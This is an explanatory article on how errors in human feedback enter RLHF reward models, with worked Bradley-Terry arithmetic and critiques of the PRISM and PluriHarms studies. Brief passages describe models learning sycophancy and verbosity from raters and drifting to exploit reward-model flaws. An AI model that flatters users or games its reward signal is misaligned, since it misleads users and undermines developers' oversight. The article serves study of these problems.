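# Errors in human feedback, and how repeated questions, subgroups and aggregation reduce them

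## How human judgements become a training signal, and what errors they carry

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of chat assistants use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or appropriate answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. The quality of the trained system depends on those choices, which contain errors. People answer differently on different days, they disagree with one another, and sometimes nearly all of them are biased in the same direction. The three main statistical remedies are asking the same people the same question again, grouping people by shared preferences, and combining many people's judgements. Each reduces some errors but not others.

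A *rater*, in what follows, is anyone whose judgement serves as feedback: a paid annotator, a participant in a study or an ordinary user.

### From one choice to a trained model

In PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements, someone asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One language model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another replies that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses this pair as its running example.

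*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of what happens to such a choice. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate model answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives a single number for any prompt and response. In the final step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used no human labels, so the contractors' rankings affected the finished system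 only through the reward model.

Fitting a reward model to human judgements saves human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to deep learning, using Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per pair. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the game or simulator, because the reward model scored the rest.

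The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the Ramaphosa answer is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. With equal rewards it would be 50%. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the prediction, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that choices can only identify differences in reward, much as chess ratings are only meaningful relative to each other.

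To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the choices in the data are as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picks Ramaphosa and 2.13 if the rater picks Zuma. Surprising choices therefore have the most influence on the parameters, and a slip of the finger has as much influence as an equally surprising choice that reflects an unusual taste.

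The number of comparisons in a dataset can also overstate how much independent evidence it contains. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one person at one sitting. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together.

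In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Without this penalty, the language model can drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Even with it, errors in the judgements are more serious here than in an opinion poll, because training pushes the model towards responses that score well. If raters slightly over-reward long answers, the model will learn to write long answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same name) lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user) among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

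Two later developments change the pipeline but do not remove the problem. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same logistic curve. Developers also now mix human comparisons with comparisons from other AI systems, though according to Lambert the proportions used in the latest models are not public.

### What the formula takes for granted

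The Bradley-Terry formula, as developers normally use it, has a reward for each response but no term for the rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind this practice: each person has a preference about the responses, the task captures that preference, and combining people's answers when they disagree recovers the true signal. The third amounts to assuming that all raters share a single reward function and disagree only because of error.

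The model also makes more technical assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a one-dimensional reward, and no effect from the individual annotator, and notes that these often fail in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model as deliberately minimal, a workable likelihood for pairwise choices that doesn't imply human values are really a single number. That is a fair defence of the formula as a way to summarise data, but it is less reassuring when a training algorithm maximises that summary.

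Doubts about the first presupposition, that preferences exist and are stable, are much older than language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea that preferences can be quantified back through Bentham to the seventeenth century, and point out that economists never settled whether they can be. Reinforcement learning was developed for control problems in which the same action in the same state earns the same reward, but people's preferences change over time.

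InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, but this figure alone can't show how badly the assumptions fail, because noise and differences of opinion can both produce it. Suppose, for simplicity, that all raters share one reward function and every pair of responses has the same gap in reward. If each rater independently picks the better response with probability 0.84, two raters agree about 73% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Now suppose instead that no rater ever wavers, but 84% prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two raters drawn at random again agree about 73% of the time. A single answer from each rater is not enough to distinguish these cases. Ouyang and colleagues had even less information about most comparisons, because to limit costs they had only one contractor label each one.

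OpenAI ran one test that bears on the shared reward function. Its researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The small difference suggests that one function served this pool fairly well. But the pool was about 40 people, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had chosen them partly for their agreement with its own researchers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well one function would serve everybody else.

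In the plain formula, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. But real raters misclick however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues corrected for this early on by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. The predicted 88% in the South African example then becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 84%, and the prediction can never exceed 95%, however wide the gap. This correction accounts for slips but still treats all raters as one person with a single rate of slips.

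### Judgement, preference and interest

A *judgement* is the choice, ranking or score a rater gives. A *preference* is the rater's underlying ordering of the options, if the rater has one. An *interest* is what is good for the rater, or what the rater would want if fully informed and after reflection.

For the person who asked about the South African president, the judgement, the preference and the interest plausibly all pointed to the same reply, but the three can easily differ. If a tired rater means to click on the Ramaphosa answer and hits the other one, the judgement differs from the preference. Another rater does not know who the president is, likes short replies and clicks on "Jacob Zuma" every time. That judgement matches the preference, but neither matches the interest, because Zuma left office in 2018. A third rater does not care either way and clicks on something only because the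 form requires it, a kind of answer that survey researchers have documented for decades.

The rater who prefers short replies would have perfect *test-retest reliability*, which is how far a rater's answers agree when the same question is repeated. *Validity* is whether a judgement measures what people take it to measure. The clicks on "Jacob Zuma" are valid evidence of what this rater likes, but not of what would serve the rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, raise the same worry about the ratings they collected, noting that people can prefer things that are against their own interests because they are short-sighted or lack information. Their example is participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm.

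Paid annotation adds another gap because the data records the preferences of a rater, who is often not the user whose interests are at stake. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted from the text alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong.

### An additive model of a score

To see what each remedy can do, it helps to split a single score into parts. Take the score that one rater gives one response on one occasion and write it as a sum:

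score = v + g + p + e + b

The *shared value* v is the response's average worth across the whole population. The *subgroup difference* g is how far the rater's subgroup (people with similar preferences) differs from that average, and the *personal difference* p is how far the rater differs from the subgroup. The *error of the occasion* e comes from fatigue, distraction, a misread sentence or careless use of the slider. The *systematic error* b is common to all raters, such as a tendency to mistake length for thoroughness.

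Some invented numbers on a 100-point scale show how these combine. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a shared value of 70. The rater belongs to a subgroup that dislikes hedging (−8), minds it less than the rest of the subgroup does (+5), is distracted today (−4) and, like everyone, gives extra credit for length (+6). The recorded score is 69, which is close to the shared value only because the four departures nearly cancel. The rater's own preference is 70 − 8 + 5, or 67, and the subgroup's value is 62. Whether 69 is a good measurement depends on which of these three values it is meant to measure.

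The approach has a long history in psychology and survey research. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) adapt it to data labelling and separate error from the item itself, stable error from the person, and passing error from the situation. In their illustrations, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge makes a stable error by twice marking as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. Another annotator makes a passing error by correctly marking as true the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then marking it as false on the next trial. The team found evidence for every component of their model in a dataset where several annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another.

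Now suppose the target is the subgroup's value, v + g. Draw n people at random from the subgroup, ask each of them k times, and average all nk scores. Since v and g are the same in every score, they drop out when the target is subtracted from the average:

average score − (v + g) = b + (mean of the n personal differences) + (mean of the nk occasion errors)

Let personal differences have mean zero and variance τ² within the subgroup, and let occasion errors have mean zero and variance σ², all independent of one another. The mean of n independent quantities has the variance of one of them divided by n. Squaring the right-hand side and taking expectations makes the cross terms vanish, which leaves the mean squared error, the expected squared distance between the average score and the target:

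mean squared error = b² + τ²/n + σ²/(nk)

The last two terms match a result that *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) uses to plan psychology experiments. In that result, the variance of participants' averages is the between-person variance, plus the within-person variance divided by the number of trials.

Repeating a question raises k, which shrinks only the occasion term. A thousand answers from one person give an excellent estimate of that person's view but do not reduce τ². Aggregating across people raises n, which shrinks both the personal and the occasion terms. Neither method reduces b². *Noise*, in the strict sense, is error that varies from one answer to the next and shrinks when independent answers are averaged. Systematic error is in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it.

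The formula assumes that all n people come from the right subgroup, so raters have to be grouped before it applies. Suppose half of them come from a subgroup with g = −8 and half from one with g = +8. Their average then settles near v, which is 8 points too high for the first subgroup and 8 too low for the second. This adds 64 to the squared error for each subgroup, and, like b², that term doesn't shrink when more raters are added in the same mix. Sorting the raters by subgroup removes it, but each subgroup's estimate then uses half as many people, so the two terms other than b² double.

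Whether the personal difference p counts as error depends on the target. If the aim is a model for one particular person, the target is v + g + p, so p is part of what the developer wants to know. The average of that person's own k answers then has a mean squared error of b² + σ²/k. If the developer instead uses the average of n other members of the subgroup, the error is b² + τ² + τ²/n + σ²/(nk), which never falls below b² + τ², however many raters there are. The group's average may still be the better guess when the person has given only a single careless answer, but not when they have given many answers. Chew and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks with one shared truth, where stable differences between annotators count as error, from tasks in which each annotator may have a truth of their own.

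What belongs in b also depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure preference, b contains bias from the wording or the interface. b also includes the effect of anything raters commonly like that is bad for them if the score is meant to measure what is good for raters. A gap between liking and benefit that is peculiar to one person goes into p instead, where it can't be distinguished from taste.

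The arithmetic assumes independence, which is easy to break. Five repeats within ten minutes share the rater's mood and memory of the first answer, so they carry less information than five repeats over five weeks. When a rater compares two responses, only the difference between their scores matters, so any part of p or b that raises both scores equally cancels out. A generous rater and a harsh one can therefore make identical choices, but a preference for longer responses still affects the choice unless the two responses are equally long.

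The parts can be large in practice. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses a multilingual benchmark of affective text generation with three human annotators. Of the variance among its random factors, 29.1% came from annotators' general severity or leniency, 22.9% from annotators differing over particular items and 32.6% from residual noise. Differences between the AI systems, which the benchmark is meant to measure, made up 0.7% of the total variation. Three annotators are too few to estimate these shares precisely, and the shares will differ for other tasks. In the eight psychology and neuroscience datasets that Baker and colleagues reanalysed, variation within a person always exceeded variation between people, but those datasets contained reaction times, card choices, sensory thresholds and brain recordings, which are a poor guide to opinions about chatbot answers.

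### PRISM, a dataset that keeps track of the rater

Most preference datasets do not record who gave which answer, so they lack the information needed to separate these parts. Kirk and colleagues recorded it in PRISM, for which they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The sample includes about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity, and smaller groups from 33 other countries. It still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

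Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI system. They were then asked to hold six conversations with chatbots on topics they chose. Two were on anything, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something people around them would disagree about. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the same prompt side by side. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two new answers from it. The team told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which limits the effect of length, and gave participants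 no definition of a good answer. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each tied to a pseudonymous profile.

The slider records how strongly someone prefers one answer to another, which a simple choice does not. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is also harder to use, which adds noise to each person's scores, and that one participant's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Comparing a participant's scores within a single opening turn avoids the second problem, because their general tendency to score high or low cancels out.

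Letting participants choose their own topics makes the additive model harder to estimate from PRISM. Participants rated answers to prompts they had written themselves, so the dataset has dozens of ratings from a typical person but few cases of many people judging the same thing. The procedure also did not include showing participants an earlier answer again. Some participants happened to write near-identical prompts, including seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Across such clusters of prompts, people's ratings still differed when the question was the same. Two years later, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants from 52 countries to judge new models, some of which the team had trained on those same people's earlier ratings.

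## Preferences that are missing, made on the spot or misreported

The additive model of a score assumes that each rater has a settled view of each response, to which various errors are added. But a rater may have no opinion about two replies, or may form one only because the task requires an answer. Two raters may understand the instructions differently and so answer different questions. A rater may also pick one reply and fail to notice when the screen presents the other as their choice. The dataset contains only a click or a number, so it looks the same in all these cases.

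### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, describe answers given months apart as essentially random, which suggests that many respondents had no attitude to measure. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Well-informed people also give them on questions they have never thought about.

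The damage to a reward model depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose 40% of raters have an opinion about two replies, A and B, and 80% of those prefer A, while everyone else chooses at random. A then wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62% of the choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is chosen, so the model still ranks A higher but learns a gap of 0.49 instead of the 1.39 it would have learned from the raters with an opinion alone.

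However, people without a view may not choose at random. If three quarters of them pick the longer reply, and B is longer, A's share falls to 47% and the reward model learns to score B higher. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in that ranking.

### Preferences built while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ordering of the options before someone asks. They build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Some of the evidence came from gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein had published in 1971. Many people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one, and no single ordering of the two gambles can produce both answers.

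Such *preference reversals* matter for datasets that record scores. Kirk and colleagues used sliders in PRISM partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. The conversion assumes that a participant who scored A above B would also have picked A if asked to choose between them, and reversals show that this doesn't always hold.

Wording has similar effects. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. One explanation, from the political scientist John Zaller, is that a person holds many considerations about an issue and draws on those that come to mind at the time. If three quarters of a rater's considerations favour reply A, the rater would pick A about three times in four.

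Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this would be a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. They object to variation that depends on the wording of the question or the order of the replies, because a model should not learn these effects.

Some researchers have tried to use this sensitivity. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes designing rater training and questions so that people's answers fit the formula the algorithm assumes. One of its three experiments changes only the question. The tasks involve sequences of actions, which one formula scores by the reward collected and another by how far the decisions fall short of the best ones. A sequence of bad decisions with a lucky outcome can therefore be preferred under the first formula but not the second.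 Most feedback on language models concerns a single response, for which the formulas largely coincide, so the method is less useful there.

### One word, several questions

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. Reply A explains how to claim unemployment benefit, and reply B offers sympathy and asks how the person is coping. Two raters may agree that A is more practical and B is kinder but disagree about which is more helpful, because one takes "helpful" to mean practical and the other takes it to mean supportive.

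Psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology, call this a failure of *measurement invariance*, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Asking again would not expose it, because each rater would repeat their earlier answer. In the additive model, the disagreement would be counted in the personal difference p, or in the subgroup difference g if whole groups read the word differently, so it would look like a difference in taste. If a developer then trained a separate model for each rater, that would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer question, such as which reply gives more usable advice, might have removed.

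Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or checking for *differential item functioning*, where people who match on the trait in question still answer a particular item differently. Differences in how raters read the criteria can't always be separated from differences in what they value. Two people who argue about whether an assistant ought to comfort or inform may also be disagreeing about what matters, in which case rewording the criteria won't settle the disagreement.

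### Searching two datasets for contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of harm judgements. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people in the United States each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful and accurate reply would be. An example marked each end of the scale (a question about the weather in Seattle, and one about trafficking children), and participants relied on their own values to score prompts in between.

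Neither dataset repeats questions by design, so the team searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The threshold for a near-repeat was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice. The team counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

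Both counts include some reasonable behaviour. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs had both identical prompts and identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of those pairs to differ in harm. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researchers considered worse, and so was right by the study's own standard.

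The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant contradicted themselves on 56% of their own similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. In a robustness check in the appendix, the same threshold gives 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are classed as inconsistent. The larger pool probably includes different replies that a participant scored side by side for a single prompt.

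The reported average gap of 23.7 points seems to come from the larger pool too. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce a gap that large. So the 56% figure is not good evidence of how often people contradict themselves.

### Forty-four identical repeats

The clearest PRISM evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. The researchers coded each case on five features: the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria for judging the response conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They then sorted the cases into four classes.

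| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed this as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. One of the artefacts involved a reply that only repeated the user's question. A rater scored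 it at 1 and then 47, presumably without reading it properly the second time. The only preference classed as genuine but unsettled concerned a reply in which an AI agreed with a political statement about insurrection, which was scored at 63 and 85.

These figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out repeats with scores less than 15 points apart, so the 25 non-attitudes are a share of the contradictions, not of all the answers. A study that repeats questions on purpose avoids this problem. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

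The sorting also relied on judgement and on partly circular reasoning. The team used content to assign the classes, then cited the close match between content and class as evidence that the classes are meaningful. For example, they had decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they had to class contradictory scores for greetings as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical from outside.

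PRISM's side-by-side scoring suggests another explanation. People may have been scoring each reply relative to the others shown. A person could reasonably give a plain "Hi there!" 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside a warmer one. The slider's number was also hidden, so nobody could deliberately repeat an earlier score.

Some of the repeated ratings may have been given at the same time. Several of the prompts, such as a thank-you for investing advice and the remark about insurrection, read like turns in the middle of a conversation. The two replies at such a turn came from the same model and could have been identical. A participant who saw identical replies side by side and scored them differently would be breaking a tie, perhaps at random. The paper treats the ratings as coming from different occasions but doesn't report how far apart they were.

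### The same request in different words

For the PluriHarms pairs, the researchers asked whether people respond to a prompt's request or to its phrasing. They judged three of the seven pairs equivalent. In one of these, the first prompt asked for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to increase the reactor's power by adjusting boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

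Most people were more consistent than that. Across the three pairs of equivalent prompts, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for two prompts about finding security flaws in software, but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

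On the four pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues expected to differ, 7.9% of score pairs reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers class the wide gaps on equivalent prompts as constructed preferences and the reversals as non-attitudes, but allow that some reversals may reflect unusual values.

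The equivalent pairs may not be equivalent. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed prompt, graded from benign to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same seed into the final set. Two similar prompts may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. Participants gave the two reactor prompts average scores of 79.6 and 64.7, so as a group they found the first one worse. They may have reacted to frightening wording, or seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and pursuing power output. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompt was worse in the other pairs, and the paper recommends independent checks.

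The team also ran a small survey in which 15 people scored two pairs of reworded harm prompts. Two of them (about 13%) changed their scores by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings. Yet the average shift across the two pairs was 17.7 points, which is hard to explain unless nearly everyone else's scores also shifted by almost 15 points in the same direction. With so few participants, the survey adds little to the main result.

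### Less consistent raters and harm labels

According to the paper, inconsistent raters push harm scores down. Raters with above-median inconsistency judged the PluriHarms prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the rest did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If the paper is right, averaging over more people will not remove the effect.

In this analysis, however, "inconsistency" has nothing to do with giving different answers to the same question. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

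inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But PluriHarms mixes mild and serious prompts by design, so a careful rater should give varied scores within a theme.

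Suppose one rater scores five prompts about child safety 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and another scores them 10, 40, 60, 90 and 100. The variances are 14 and 1,080. If random sets of five prompts have an average variance of 900 for both raters, dividing by that average gives ratios of 0.02 and 1.2. The second rater has a lower average score and counts as far less consistent, but may have distinguished a worried parent's question from a predator's. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts rather than how settled their views are.

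To estimate the effect on labels, the team repeatedly simulated panels of five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the inconsistent raters, which discards half of all raters, flipped this majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives different numbers. Seventeen of the 150 labels (11%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of prompts, which may be the source of the 18.6% figure.

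A flipped label shows that the choice of raters matters but doesn't show which label is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or down-weighting raters would improve a reward model.

Developers would also struggle to screen raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Raters did not fall into a good group and a bad one either. Their ratios averaged well below 1, so most people's scores had more structure than chance would produce.

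Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the harm scores contain real information about individuals. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1, 100 of a person's scores as examples and asked it to predict the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when the examples were the group's average scores. If a person's scores were mostly non-attitudes, they would not help so much in predicting the rest. But part of the gain could come from learning whether a person tends to give high scores, which is little evidence of their opinions on particular prompts.

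### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for the contradictions is that people weren't paying attention. PluriHarms participants answered 60 survey questions and then scored 150 prompts, which took a median of 65 minutes. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that the contradictions depend on wording and content. They give no figures for the claim about attention checks.

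Their results give some support to the second part. Wide gaps were over four times as common for the reactor prompts as for the Goldman Sachs questions, but random clicking should produce them at about the same rate on every pair of prompts. Random clicking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the wide gaps. Skimming might, because a technical prompt is easier to misread than a simple one, and someone who skims occasionally can still pass every attention check.

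Some critics accept that the contradictions are real but argue that statisticians can already handle them by giving each rater a separate noise level in the Bradley-Terry formula, or by adding effects for particular items. The researchers reply that developers should handle the four cases differently: discard or down-weight non-attitudes, improve how they elicit constructed preferences, repair faulty tasks and train on genuine preferences. A model that treats all four as different amounts of noise can't be used to distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording. The researchers add that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards leniency, but that argument depends on the inconsistency ratio and so has the same problems.

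The first argument is stronger, though it doesn't rule out a statistical solution. In the paper's notation, a rater's underlying preference between two options can be 1, 0 or ∅ (no preference), and the answer also depends on a condition c, which covers wording, order and timing. A statistical model could include all of these parts, with a class of raters who have no preference and click by habit. But standard preference data contain one answer under one condition, and many combinations of preference and habit would fit it equally well. To estimate such a model, developers would need answers from the same people under varied conditions, which is also what Ghafouri and colleagues ask for.

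### Choices that raters do not recognise

Even a rater with a definite preference may lose track of it. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The psychologists called this *choice blindness*.

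An experiment from March 2026 tested whether people notice when a chatbot reply they rejected is presented as the one they chose. Fifty fluent English speakers, recruited through Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had released publicly for training assistants. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with one reply, labelled as the one they had chosen as better, and were asked to justify the choice in writing. On four of those ten pages, the reply was the one they had rejected. The page never showed the two replies side by side or gave the letter of the chosen one. All participants learned about the deception afterwards.

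Participants did not report the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). A swap counted as detected only if the participant's justification said that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected. A participant who only criticised the reply, felt puzzled, or suspected a technical fault and carried on was therefore counted as not noticing.

The justifications suggest that people were less oblivious than the 91% implies. In 69 cases, participants described the reply they had originally chosen, for instance by praising detail that only that reply contained. They apparently remembered their reasons and barely looked at the new page. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either reply. Only 42, or 21% of the swaps, fitted the substituted reply. Language models first sorted the justifications, and the experimenters checked the results by hand.

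People who miss a swap may still have had good reasons for their original choice. The software recorded each choice before the swap, while both replies were on the screen, and a person can forget a moment later which text was which. Forgetting is especially likely when the two replies are similar, and the selection rules excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording. Ordinary annotation is also less likely to confuse people, since it often keeps both replies in view and doesn't ask for a justification.

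The result does count against using written explanations to check whether a choice reflects a settled preference, because a plausible reason is weak evidence if people can also give one for a choice they never made. A better test, which the experiment did not include, would have been to show the same 50 people the original pairs again on another day, without a swap, and count how often they picked the same reply.

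## Steady judgements that still miss a person's interests

The rater who always clicked on "Jacob Zuma" was consistent but still rewarded a reply that did not serve them. That mistake was factual, but other cases are harder to settle. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay and gets two replies: A, a finished essay, and B, a set of questions that would help the student write one. The student picks A today and would pick it again next month. Whether choosing A is a mistake depends on what counts as the student's interest, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

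### Three accounts of interest

On the simplest account, what is good for people is whatever they prefer now. The student prefers A, so the feedback contains no error. This makes feedback easy to interpret, but the account is hard to accept when a preference rests on a factual mistake. It implies that someone who prefers a confident reply about a drug dose, without knowing the dose is wrong, has an interest in getting the wrong dose.

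The economist John Harsanyi dealt with such cases in 1977 by distinguishing a person's *manifest* preferences from their *true* ones. Manifest preferences are those that behaviour reveals, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind to choose. If the student would switch to B after thinking about next month's exam, B is in their interest, but if the course is a formality and they would still want the finished essay, A is.

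On a third account, some things are good for people whatever they would prefer. Its defenders usually mention pleasure, knowledge, friendship or health. If understanding a subject is good in itself, B may be better even for a student who would choose A after full reflection.

Both accounts that go beyond present preference can be criticised as paternalistic. Nobody can observe what the student would want with full information, so a developer has to guess, and the guess is likely to resemble what the developer would want. If the assistant then withholds the essay, it overrides an adult's decision about their own work based on a stranger's guess.

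Defenders reply that someone can judge what is good for a person without deciding what anyone may do to that person. A developer can believe that B would serve the student better and still build an assistant that supplies A on request. They add that training on raw choices isn't neutral either. A person who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes they had stopped has two conflicting preferences, and a developer who trains a system on the scrolling has sided with one of them.

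The reply works better for informed preferences than for the third account, because the informed-preference account leaves the final judgement to the person. The developer can show the student the missing facts or ask again after the exam, and the student's answer may show that the developer was wrong. If knowledge is good for the student whatever the student thinks, nothing the student says could count against the developer. The informed-preference account is enough for most of the experiments on feedback, because they concern choices that people would probably take back if they knew all the relevant facts.

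### Immediate appeal and later benefit

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to argue that even online platforms designed only to please their users can harm them, because the platforms infer what people want from what people do.

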